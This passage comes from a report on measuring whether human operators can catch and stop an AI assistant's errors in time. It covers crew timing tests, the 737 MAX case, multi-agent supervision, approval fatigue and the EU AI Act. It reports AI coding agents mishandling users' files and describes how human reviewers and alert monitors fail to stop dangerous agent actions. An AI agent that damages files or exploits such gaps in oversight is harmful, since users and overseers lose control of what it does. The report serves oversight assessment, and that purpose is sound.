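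| Crews' times, in minutes | Mean | Slowest crew plus margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5, 5.5, 6 and 6.5 | 5.6 | 8.5 | Passes both tests |
| 4.5, 5.5, 6 and 8.5 | 6.1 | 10.5 | Fails both tests |

The slow crew in the second row finished less than two minutes before line A tripped, so one wrong selection could have made them too late.

The two tests can also disagree. If all four crews took 7 minutes, each would have enough time, but the mean would exceed the estimate of 6. The company would have to find out what its analysis had missed, since the same omission might matter more in another scenario. If three crews took 4 minutes and the other took 9, the mean would be 5.25, below the estimate, but the slowest crew would be too close to the limit.

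Passing both tests once is limited evidence of reliability. If each of the four crews had a one-in-four chance of being too slow on a given day, all four would still pass about 32% of the time (0.75⁴). The company can learn more by timing each crew in several scenarios and on more than one day.

### Validating the whole control room

Integrated system validation tests the equipment, software, procedures, training and staff together. A 1997 report for the NRC, *Integrated System Validation* by O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, explains that separate tests are not enough because the performance of the whole system depends on how its components and the people interact. Engineers used to regard a complex system as validated once they had shown that its components were reliable.

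The test should support sound conclusions about how the system will perform in operation. O'Hara and colleagues divide this requirement into four forms of validity. The table shows one way a company could violate each form when testing a grid assistant.

| Form of validity | What it requires | How the grid test could violate it |
|---|---|---|
| System representation | People, equipment and events resemble those in real operation | The developer's engineers take the place of shift operators |
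| Performance representation | The measures cover everything important | The testers time the rejection of the proposal but not the relief of line A |
| Test design | The procedure does not distort the results | An instructor reminds crews about outage records just before the run |
| Statistical conclusion | The data support the conclusion drawn from them | The company declares the assistant safe after one crew succeeds |

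For existing plants, the NRC expects every crew to take part in the tests, with current licences for the unit. They work in real time on a simulator of that plant, following its procedures. For actions outside the control room, operators use the actual equipment or an accurate copy, and the test accounts for travel time, lighting and communications. When a company relies on operators to respond if a digital protection system fails, the scenarios have to include a range of failures in that system and in the displays.

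The company should set the pass criteria before the first run. If it sets them after seeing the results, it can choose a limit that its slowest crew meets. In the NRC's method, the estimate, the margin and the time available all come from the analysis phase, so the crews' results cannot influence them.

Simulator sessions, like frequent seeded errors, make operators more alert than usual, so even a good validation probably somewhat overestimates how fast they respond in normal operation. Testers can reduce this error by giving crews routine work and starting the emergency late in the session.

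### What Boeing's simulator tests left out

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a company can test people's responses and still misjudge them. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was conventional automation that followed fixed rules, not AI. When pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down if a sensor measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Pilots could counter this with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

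A false sensor reading activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in all. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined Boeing's safety assessment in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). In line with Federal Aviation Administration guidance, Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognize the unwanted movement and counter it with normal use of the controls. It also assumed that they would immediately relieve the force on the controls and, if the movement continued, follow a memorized procedure. On that basis, it classified the hazard as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic".

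Boeing assessed how pilots in a simulator responded when the tail surface moved as MCAS would have moved it. But it did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause the movement, so the pilots faced a fairly clear problem in which the trim wheel turned, the control column became heavier and the nose dropped.

On the real flights, the false reading also triggered a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, and made the captain's airspeed and altitude readings differ from the first officer's. The pilots had to work out what these warnings had in common and which procedure to follow first, while holding the nose up. Boeing had tested how pilots responded to the movement without these other warnings.

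On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the pilots worked through three checklists, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. On the flight that crashed, the crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements in six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian crew apparently did switch off the electric trim, but this was not enough to restore safe flight. The aircraft was still pitched towards the ground, and they had to keep pulling on the column. The recorded data suggest that the electric trim was on again shortly before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

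The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses. It recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a failure could produce, and that the FAA develop better ways to test assumptions about pilots. These conclusions drew on preliminary accident findings, and the NTSB noted that design, training and experience also affect how pilots respond. The case shows that a response test can mislead if it reproduces a fault's effect without its cause, but it can't be used to estimate how often operators of AI assistants would act too late.

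Testers could easily make the same mistake with the grid assistant. If they just open the wrong breaker in the simulator, the crew sees a sudden overload on line B and responds to it. If they instead omit line C's outage from the records, the crew also faces a confident proposal, a screen that supports it and perhaps a forecast based on the same error.

### When the AI is wrong but still working

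The digital failures in the NRC's guidance include lost alarms, blank displays and computer-based procedures that stop working. Crews may struggle without these tools, but they can usually tell that something is missing. An AI assistant that gives plausible but wrong advice still appears to be working, so a validation designed for failed equipment needs additions to cover this case.

Testers should mix wrong proposals in with correct ones, as in a seeded-error test, and start timing no later than when the wrong proposal appears. If they start when the crew first expresses doubt, they leave out the time before that, which may be the longest part of the response. They should stop timing only when the danger has passed, not when the crew rejects the proposal.

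Some crews may never notice the error, and the company must count them as failures. Suppose three crews take 4.5, 5.5 and 6 minutes, while the fourth approves the wrong switching. If the company averages only the recorded times, it gets a mean of 5.3 minutes, which is shorter than the mean when all four crews succeeded.

Testers should also leave the assistant running after the crew rejects its proposal, because it might repeat the proposal or offer a slightly different one. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), one participant waited 10 to 20 seconds before helping a robot that was stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself. More experienced participants generally gave the robot more time to act alone. This was reasonable for a slow robot, but the same wait would use up to a sixth of a two-minute veto window. The wait counts towards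 time required even though the operator has already noticed the problem.

The company also needs to time operators who have been relying on the assistant. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, a 2025 study, notes that taking over after automation fails can be slower than working without automation. The grid company's six-minute estimate could therefore be too low if it comes from the years when operators did all the switching by hand. Timing the same crews with a correct assistant, a wrong one and none would show how much a wrong proposal delays them.

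When a proposal is wrong, the most plausible operator error may be to accept it. If accepting it overloads line B within seconds, the operator has no time to recover, and adding two minutes to the margin would not make the action safe. The company would need an interlock or another limit that works before the breaker opens.

### One operator and several AI agents

A crew that passes a test with one assistant may be too slow when supervising several. In its staffing guidance, the NRC asks companies to combine a demanding emergency with the other tasks that would compete for the crew's attention. It warns that high workload can make performance "fragile" even when a crew finishes on time, because any further complication may be too much. It also warns that too little work can cause inattention, so giving an operator more to supervise is not always harmful.

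In *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), 23 people remotely guided simulated automated vehicles through road works, with one to four vehicles asking for help at the same time. As the number of requests rose, vehicles waited longer for attention and participants missed more requests. Average workload on a 20-point scale rose from 5.50 with one request to 7.77 with two, 8.85 with three and 9.54 with four.

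Participants had two minutes regardless of how many vehicles needed help, so they were bound to miss at least somewhat more requests as that number rose. They were also young adults with no experience of remote operation, so professionals might do better. The method of control greatly affected how long vehicles waited. They waited least when participants chose from paths suggested by the system, and longest when participants had to draw the path themselves. Good suggestions can evidently help one person serve more machines, but the results do not show how often someone in a hurry would choose a bad one.

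Some software developers now supervise several coding agents at once. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers, eight of whom usually ran three agent sessions in parallel. The developers sometimes didn't notice when an agent had stalled or was waiting for an answer. *ParallelPilot* cites measurements showing that even one agent writes about six to nine times as fast as adults read.

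They then gave 16 developers a planning tool and a dashboard that showed which agents needed attention. In short coding tasks, the developers completed 63% more work per minute than with their usual tools. They supervised 3.3 agents at their busiest, up from 2.3. But they did not report significantly more control or more success in redirecting agents. These self-ratings don't directly measure intervention. Still, a company that counted only completed work might assign developers more agents without making them any better at correcting the agents.

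### How long a request has to wait

When several agents share one operator, time required includes the wait before the operator begins. *SARC* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, applies a standard formula from queueing theory:

average wait = probability of having to wait ÷ (number of operators × requests each can handle per hour − requests arriving per hour).

With one operator, the probability that a problem will have to wait equals the share of time the operator is busy. Suppose each assistant raises two problems an hour at random, and each problem takes the operator six minutes on average. The operator can then handle ten problems an hour.

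| Assistants per operator | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait | Wait plus handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 2 | 40% | 4 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 3 | 60% | 9 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 4 | 80% | 24 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 5 | 100% | Grows without limit | The operator never catches up |

With two assistants, the operator is idle more than half the time, but the average problem already takes the full ten minutes. About 27% of problems would wait more than four minutes before the operator started on them. If two operators shared four assistants, the average wait would be about 1.1 minutes, instead of four minutes if each supervised two separately, because either operator could take the next problem. Operators can also handle the most urgent problem first, but they need some way to recognize it.

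The formula assumes that problems arise independently. In a storm, several lines may overload at once, and the waits would be longer than those in the table. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a robotics paper, estimates from measurements with one robot that supervising ten would keep an operator busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. It cautions that two robots could still need help at the same moment, even if the operator's average workload is low.

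*Queue & AI* (2026) uses a model to show that AI can reduce the average human time per task while increasing the average wait. This could happen if most tasks become quick but a few become very long. Suppose tasks arrive at random, averaging six an hour, and each takes exactly six minutes by hand. The average wait is then 4.5 minutes. With AI, nine tasks in ten take two minutes to review, and the tenth takes 30 because the operator has to repair an error. The average handling time falls to 4.8 minutes, but the average wait doubles to nine minutes.

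An AI's accuracy is also a poor guide to how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At 500 outputs a day, that would be 196 reviews for the first system and 148 for the second.

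Software monitors can raise far more alerts than people can review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) gives the example of an incident that produces 5,000 alerts at a company whose staff can review about 50 a week. Clearing them would take nearly two years, during which the agents could continue to do damage. The paper proposes that AI companies measure how long people take to review an alert and fix the problem. Measuring this would help even before an incident, because reviewers can be overloaded long before a failure gets past them, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

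SARC classifies human review as too slow when the expected wait is longer than the time in which someone can still undo the action. The company can then add operators, send them fewer requests, block that type of action, or have the system refuse it unless someone approves. A refusal, however, would leave line A overloaded.

### Approving hundreds of requests

An approval request pauses the agent, so the operator could take as long as necessary, but people hurry because other work is waiting. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped the review when short of time.

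Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most requests are probably for safe commands, so this figure alone does not prove carelessness. In a more informative test using dangerous commands, Anthropic's testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), according to the website Hyrax. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for its automated mode, but the decline within sessions is what research on fatigue would predict.

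Some users stop reviewing an agent's actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which users had set the agent to proceed without asking. Users who kept approval requests on could face hundreds in a single session. In 31 cases, the request did not make clear what the command would do to the user's files, so reading it carefully might not have helped.

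Asking for approval more often can therefore make supervision worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) bases this conclusion on a model of reviewers who tire, not on an experiment with people. The rates from Anthropic's test show how it could happen. Suppose an agent issues 400 commands, including 12 dangerous ones spread evenly through the session. A reviewer who has to approve every command, and who stops 17% of the dangerous ones among the first 50 and 5% after that, would stop about 0.8 on average. If software instead selected 40 commands for review, including ten of the dangerous ones, the reviewer would stop about 1.7, roughly twice as many. More than eight of those ten would still get past the reviewer, so the worst actions need a fixed block as well.

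Operators who approve fewer individual actions are not necessarily supervising less. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users let agents proceed without approval more often, but also interrupt them more often. These users may be watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. If so, timing how quickly they answer requests would miss most of what they do. A company should let an agent make a mistake during a long task, while the operator supervises the usual number of other agents, and measure how much damage the agent does before the operator stops it.

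## What evidence an assessment should require

A company that counts its operator as a safeguard is making a claim about people, controls and timing together. An assessor, who may be a regulator, an insurer or an engineer from another department, has to decide whether to believe it. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2025) describes assumptions that make such claims look stronger than they are, including that operators know what to do, have the authority to do it and have a working way to override the system. Most of its cases concern decisions about people, such as welfare and exam grades, so they are better evidence about authority and incentives than about ten-minute emergencies.

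### The evidence file

An assessor of the grid assistant could ask for seven items. The table contrasts strong evidence for each with what a company might offer instead.

| Item | Strong evidence | Weak substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Harms to prevent | Specific harms, each with the time from the assistant's error to the damage | A policy statement that a human stays in control |
| Authority and controls | Real rejections, and how managers responded to them | A job description or an approval log |
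| Detection | Hit rates and false alarm rates from seeded errors | The assistant's accuracy score, or an explanation feature |
| Timing | Every crew's time from the wrong proposal to a safe grid | A response time written in a procedure |
| Working stop and override | Tests with the communication link slow or broken, checked at the breaker | A screenshot of the button |
| Training and staffing | Results for every shift at minimum staffing | Attendance certificates |
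| Monitoring after deployment | Regular retests and checks on a sample of accepted proposals | A year without incidents |

The list of harms comes first because an operator can guard well against some harms and be useless against others. Manheim and Homewood propose a short form for documenting each method of supervision, with fields for the risks addressed, the person's role, the conditions that make the method feasible, the ways it can fail and the plan for reviewing it. For the grid assistant, the risk would be an overload on line B after incorrect switching, and the operator's role would be to check each proposal against the outage list. The method is feasible only if that list is current. This condition is probably the most useful entry on the form, because the assessor can check whether the list is current.

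A job description is weak evidence that an operator has the authority to overrule a system. EDPS describes how Polish job centres used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups. Advisers could formally override the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. An assessor should ask to see actual cases in which operators rejected the system's output, including some in which the operator turned out to be wrong, and ask those operators what happened afterwards.

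The agreement rate in an approval log doesn't show whether operators catch errors. According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. If 5% of a system's recommendations were wrong, officers who rejected exactly those would agree with it 95% of the time. Officers who rejected one recommendation in 20 at random would have the same agreement rate but catch only 5% of the errors.

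An accuracy score has a different weakness: it measures only the assistant. If an assistant is right 99% of the time, its operator might catch all of the remaining errors or none.

Companies may also present an explanation feature as proof of oversight, and some research encourages this. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 papers on automated systems and found that they treated oversight much like transparency. But explanations can make errors harder to detect. EDPS cites an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. The company should run its detection tests with the same explanations that operators will see at work.

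To judge how quickly operators can intervene, the assessor needs to know what they were doing when the error appeared. Saghafian and colleagues cite an estimate that drivers of automated vehicles need about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before they take over. A grid operator who is on the phone to a maintenance crew will also need time to switch tasks, and a test won't measure that time if the operator is already at the right screen.

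Showing that a stop or override works takes more than one technical test. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard on human oversight published by Germany's standards institute, has separate clauses for disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it and moving the system to a safe state. On the grid, these would mean ignoring a proposal, switching a different breaker, closing a breaker that the assistant has opened, and halting the assistant while other equipment relieves line A. Engineers should test each intervention before the command goes out, after it goes out and with the network link down. They should check the breaker's position at the substation, because the control-room screen may show a cancellation that never arrived there.

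The file should record which failures each operator has practised, since attendance certificates do not show this. The EDPS recommends training people on examples of the system's failures, and cites research in which direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias. In an air traffic control example, Gaube and colleagues say oversight could fail because of unclear responsibilities between controllers and their supervisors, or because of the controllers' workload. Supervisors can merge or split sectors of airspace to even out the load. Test results from a quiet sector would be poor evidence about a busy one, so the file should also state the workload during each test.

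Some companies will respond to doubts about one operator by adding a second. EDPS distinguishes reviewers who work in sequence, where the second sees the first one's decision, from reviewers who work in parallel, where neither sees the other's. Suppose each operator misses 20% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 4% of errors. If the second operator copies the first in half of all cases, both miss 12%. The company should test the pair together instead of multiplying their separate miss rates.

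A year without incidents after deployment is weak evidence that operators can intervene effectively. If dangerous errors reach the operators at random, once a year on average, there is a 37% chance that none will occur in a given year, in which case the operators' ability to catch them would not have been tested. EDPS suggests having people review a sample of the system's decisions afterwards, with more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. These reviews come too late to prevent harm in the cases they cover, but they can uncover errors that operators accepted without anyone noticing.

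### Combining the steps in the grid example

In an invented example, the file records that operators notice 80% of the assistant's dangerous errors. They choose the right response to 90% of the errors they notice, and they act in time in 90% of those cases. The control then works 95% of the time. Operators therefore stop 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 62%, of dangerous errors. If the assistant made ten such errors a year, about four would get through.

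The separate figures also show where to spend money. A perfect control would raise the total only to 65%, whereas improving detection from 80% to 95% would raise it to 73%.

This multiplication is valid only because each figure comes from cases that passed the previous step. Suppose the company instead tests timing separately, by telling crews at the start that the proposal is wrong, and 98% of them act in time. It would calculate that operators stop 67% of dangerous errors. In real operation, perhaps half of the operators who notice the error do so at once, and 98% of them act in time. The other half notice it around minute five, and only half of them act in time. Overall, 74% of those who notice the error then act in time, and operators stop about 51% of dangerous errors.

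The control's reliability can also depend on what caused the error. Suppose it works in 99% of routine tests but only 60% of the time during a network fault, and a quarter of the assistant's dangerous errors come from such faults. It would then work for about 89% of those dangerous errors.

Ignoring the dependence between steps can also make operators look less effective than they are. Suppose half the operators are experts who notice 90% of errors and then choose correctly 90% of the time, while the other half are novices who do each 50% of the time. The average for each step is 70%, and multiplying the averages gives 49%, but the group completes both steps 53% of the time because experts account for most of the errors noticed.

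It is safer to test the whole sequence, from the wrong proposal to a safe grid, and count how often operators succeed. If they succeeded in 31 of 50 runs, the true success rate would probably be between 47% and 75%. The company should still record the steps to find out where the other 19 runs failed.

Manheim and Homewood suggest a similar calculation, "Coverage × Detection × Remediation", for cases where no other quantitative measure exists. Coverage is easy to forget, but if the operators in the example looked at only half of the assistant's actions, they would stop about 31% of its dangerous errors instead of 62%.

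### When not to count the operator as a safeguard

A company that counts the operator as a safeguard assumes that there will be fewer accidents because of them. If the assessor rejects this assumption, the operator can stay in the control room, but the system must be acceptably safe even if that person does nothing. An assessor should reject it in any of these situations:

- The time required, plus a margin, exceeds the time available.
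- The operator has no evidence of an error except data that the assistant also uses.
- The fault that misleads the assistant can also disable the override.
- Managers penalize rejections, or the workload leaves no time for checking.
- The company has no test results, or has so few that the true success rate could be far below the one it claims.

Even good results may not be enough for the worst harms. To stop 99% of dangerous errors, operators would have to succeed at each of the four steps about 99.7% of the time. In the experiments described earlier, programmers found and fixed 39% of silent defects, and physicians rejected 58% of the wrong advice from a failing AI. These were different tasks, but the results give no reason to expect 99%. Where accidents must be very rare, a company should base its safety claim mainly on fixed limits and treat the operator as extra protection.

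The EDPS warns that organisations may neglect to test an AI because they expect people to catch its defects. The assessor should therefore also reject the argument that a poor assistant is acceptable because an operator oversees it.

### What existing guidance requires

Much of the existing guidance covers how to describe human oversight, and much less covers how to measure it. Two documents deal directly with engineered systems. The first is the AI concept paper from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, which classifies AI by its relation to the people who use it. Level 1 AI assists them, Level 2 cooperates with them, and Level 3 is "advanced automation", whose end user may be remote or absent. A proposed third issue of the paper covers Level 3. The second document is a set of principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. Cybersecurity agencies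 from the United States, Australia and several other countries published it in December 2025, and one of its principles is to build in human oversight and failsafe mechanisms.

| Guidance | What it provides | Does it set a minimum for operators' performance? |
|---|---|---|
| EDPS paper | Topics for audits, including reliance on the AI, timing, interface and training | No, but it calls for standard metrics |
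| Template by Gaube and colleagues | Fields for describing the task, the overseers and what they do | No |
| Maturity model by Manheim and Homewood | Five levels, based on how well a company identifies, addresses and discloses risks | No |
| EASA's levels | A description of the person's role | No |
| Operational technology principles | Advice on oversight arrangements and failsafes | No |

EDPS comes closest to requiring measurement. It recommends that auditors examine how much operators depend on the system and whether they have enough time and information to intervene. It also recommends that organisations publish the results of empirical tests of human oversight. But EDPS does not define a good result, so a company could publish a poor one and still have followed this advice.

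The template by Gaube and colleagues is good at revealing gaps. A company describes what signals its overseers receive, how they assess risk, decide and intervene, and how each oversight tool might fail. It can leave out any field it considers irrelevant. One field is for measurable outcomes, such as lower error rates, but a careless company could enter an aim there instead of its hit rate. The air traffic control example describes controllers with deep expertise and the authority to override the AI immediately, but not how often they catch a wrong prediction.

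Manheim and Homewood adapted their maturity model from one by Microsoft. At level 1, a team has not defined its risks or does not measure its controls, and any controls it has amount to "safety-washing". At level 3, it publicly and correctly matches risks to methods of supervision but does not monitor all the important ones. At level 5, it addresses all appropriate risks, publishes its measures before the system is used, even internally, and watches for new uses and system changes. A team at level 5 could still describe its supervision accurately and have operators who miss half of the errors. Manheim and Homewood call the development of metrics for meaningful oversight rudimentary.

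EASA's levels can help an assessor decide which tests to request. For a Level 1 assistant, the assessor would concentrate on whether people notice wrong advice. For Level 3 AI with nobody present, the assessor would first want proof that a remote person can be reached and can act in time.

The NRC's method for nuclear plants is stricter than any of these five sources because it requires companies to time real crews against limits set beforehand. An assessor could adopt that requirement and use the template to organise the rest of the file.

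### The EU rules as of December 2026

The EU's AI Act covers AI in critical infrastructure in two ways. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Through Annex I, the Act also covers AI in products that fall under EU safety laws and need an independent assessment before sale.

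Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 changed the dates and scope of the requirements for high-risk systems in July 2026. In the amended text from Osborne Clarke, the requirements apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. AI used only for non-safety purposes, such as helping users or improving efficiency, is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The table applies these rules to several engineering systems, but the classification of a real system would depend on its details.

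| System | Probable position | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Grid assistant for emergency switching | High-risk under Annex III if its failure would endanger people | 2 December 2027 |
| Tool that checks planned outage requests for missing details | Not high-risk if its failure would endanger nobody | Not applicable |
| AI safety component of pressure equipment in a process plant | High-risk if the equipment needs an independent assessment | 2 August 2028 |
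| AI safety component of an aircraft | Governed by aviation law, whose future AI rules must take the Act's requirements into account | Depends on aviation rules |
| Coding agent | High-risk only if used as a safety component, for example of critical digital infrastructure | 2 December 2027, if so |

A provider can still argue that an Annex III system is not high-risk, but it must document its reasoning. It must show that the system does a limited job, such as preparing for a human assessment, and poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. The grid assistant's vendor might argue that the operator makes every decision. But where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, EDPS recommends that the organisation treat the system as if it acted by itself. Seeded-error results would help settle the argument, because if operators approve most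 of the wrong proposals, the assistant is clearly influencing their decisions.

Many existing systems will remain outside the requirements for some time. If a private grid company's assistant is in service before the relevant date, the requirements will apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

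Article 9 of the Act partly supports measuring human performance. It requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they define beforehand, and the tests must ensure that a system meets the Act's requirements, including human oversight. A regulator could reasonably use this to ask for a minimum hit rate. But the Act does not specify one, and a provider could answer that it has a duty to test the machine rather than the people who supervise it.

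A harmonised standard may settle some of this. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in several areas, including human oversight. Once the EU has published a reference to such a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary of the amendments, attributes the delay to the need to have standards and support measures in place.

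DIN published the draft standard on human oversight on 7 August 2026 and accepted public comments in Germany until 7 October. The draft has clauses on reaction time, overload, testing for automation bias and cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible. These are the right topics, but a clause on reaction time is much more useful if it requires measurement than if it accepts an estimate. DIN says the standard is intended mainly for organisations that supply AI or put it into service. A vendor could comply by using its own test participants, so an assessor of a particular control room would still need results from the people who work there.

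### What should trigger a new assessment

A test result applies to the assistant, screens and staff that took part in the test. When one of these changes, the company should repeat the parts of the assessment that the change could affect:

- After a model update, it should replay stored cases to see which proposals have changed, and repeat the detection tests if the assistant makes new kinds of error or words its proposals differently.
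- After a change to the interface, it should repeat both the detection and the timing tests.
- If it cuts the night crew from two operators to one, or replaces many experienced staff, it should repeat the timing tests with the new crew.
- If it gives the assistant a new task or wider authority, it should start again from the list of harms, because a change in use can defeat a safeguard, as with the driverless car that carries only children.
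- If operators have gone a long time without manual practice, it should test whether they can still find and carry out a remedy without the assistant.
- After an accident or near miss, it should retest the step that failed.

EDPS uses the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board, to illustrate the danger of too little preparation for manual control. Ice interrupted the airspeed readings, the autopilot disengaged, and the pilots did not recognize or correct the stall that followed. EDPS attributes their response partly to inadequate training and reliance on automation. No general rule sets how long grid operators can safely go without practice, so a company could test different groups after three, six and twelve months without it, and schedule practice before performance drops.

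The AI Act's trigger for a new assessment is narrower. It is a "substantial modification", meaning a change to the AI system that the provider's initial assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Halving the night crew does not change the AI system, but it could cause operators to intervene too late. For critical infrastructure, the Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers only disruption that is both serious and irreversible, so a company should also record near misses and blackouts that it quickly repaired.

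### Matching the cost to the risk

Companies may object that such testing costs too much, especially when they have bought a cheap assistant to save staff time. They can reduce the cost by doing the simplest checks first. An engineer might need a day to compare the time available for an intervention with an estimate of the time required, and an afternoon to try the override with the network link down. If the system fails either check, the company can skip the simulator study, because good detection results would not make up for the failure.

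A small test can disprove a bold claim, even though it cannot confirm one. Suppose a company claims that its operators catch 90% of errors, but in a test they catch only five of the first ten. If the claim were true, a result that poor would happen about once in 600 such tests. The company can then improve the operators' screen or training before paying for more tests.

The remaining effort should depend on how much harm an error could do and whether anyone could reverse it. For a coding agent that works only on a test system, checking a sample of accepted changes may be enough. If a mistake would be expensive but recoverable, the company can insert errors into routine work to see whether operators catch them. If people could be hurt and the company relies on operators to prevent that, it should pay for simulator tests with every crew. Companies that use the same assistant could share the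 cost of preparing realistic errors, but each would have to test its own operators.

A rough calculation shows when a larger test is worth its price. Suppose that, if nobody intervened, the assistant's errors would cause the $10 million blackout in the earlier interlock example often enough to cost an average of $500,000 a year. If the company believes its operators stop 90% of these errors, it expects to lose $50,000 a year. If they actually stop 62%, it will lose $190,000 a year on average. A $50,000 yearly test would reveal the $140,000 difference, and would pay for itself if the company could then eliminate more than about a third of it. If the blackout cost only $1 million, the difference would be $14,000 a year, and the test would cost more than it could save.

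A company that cannot justify the test can still use the assistant if it assumes that nobody will intervene and either pays for an interlock or restricts the assistant to actions that are safe without supervision.
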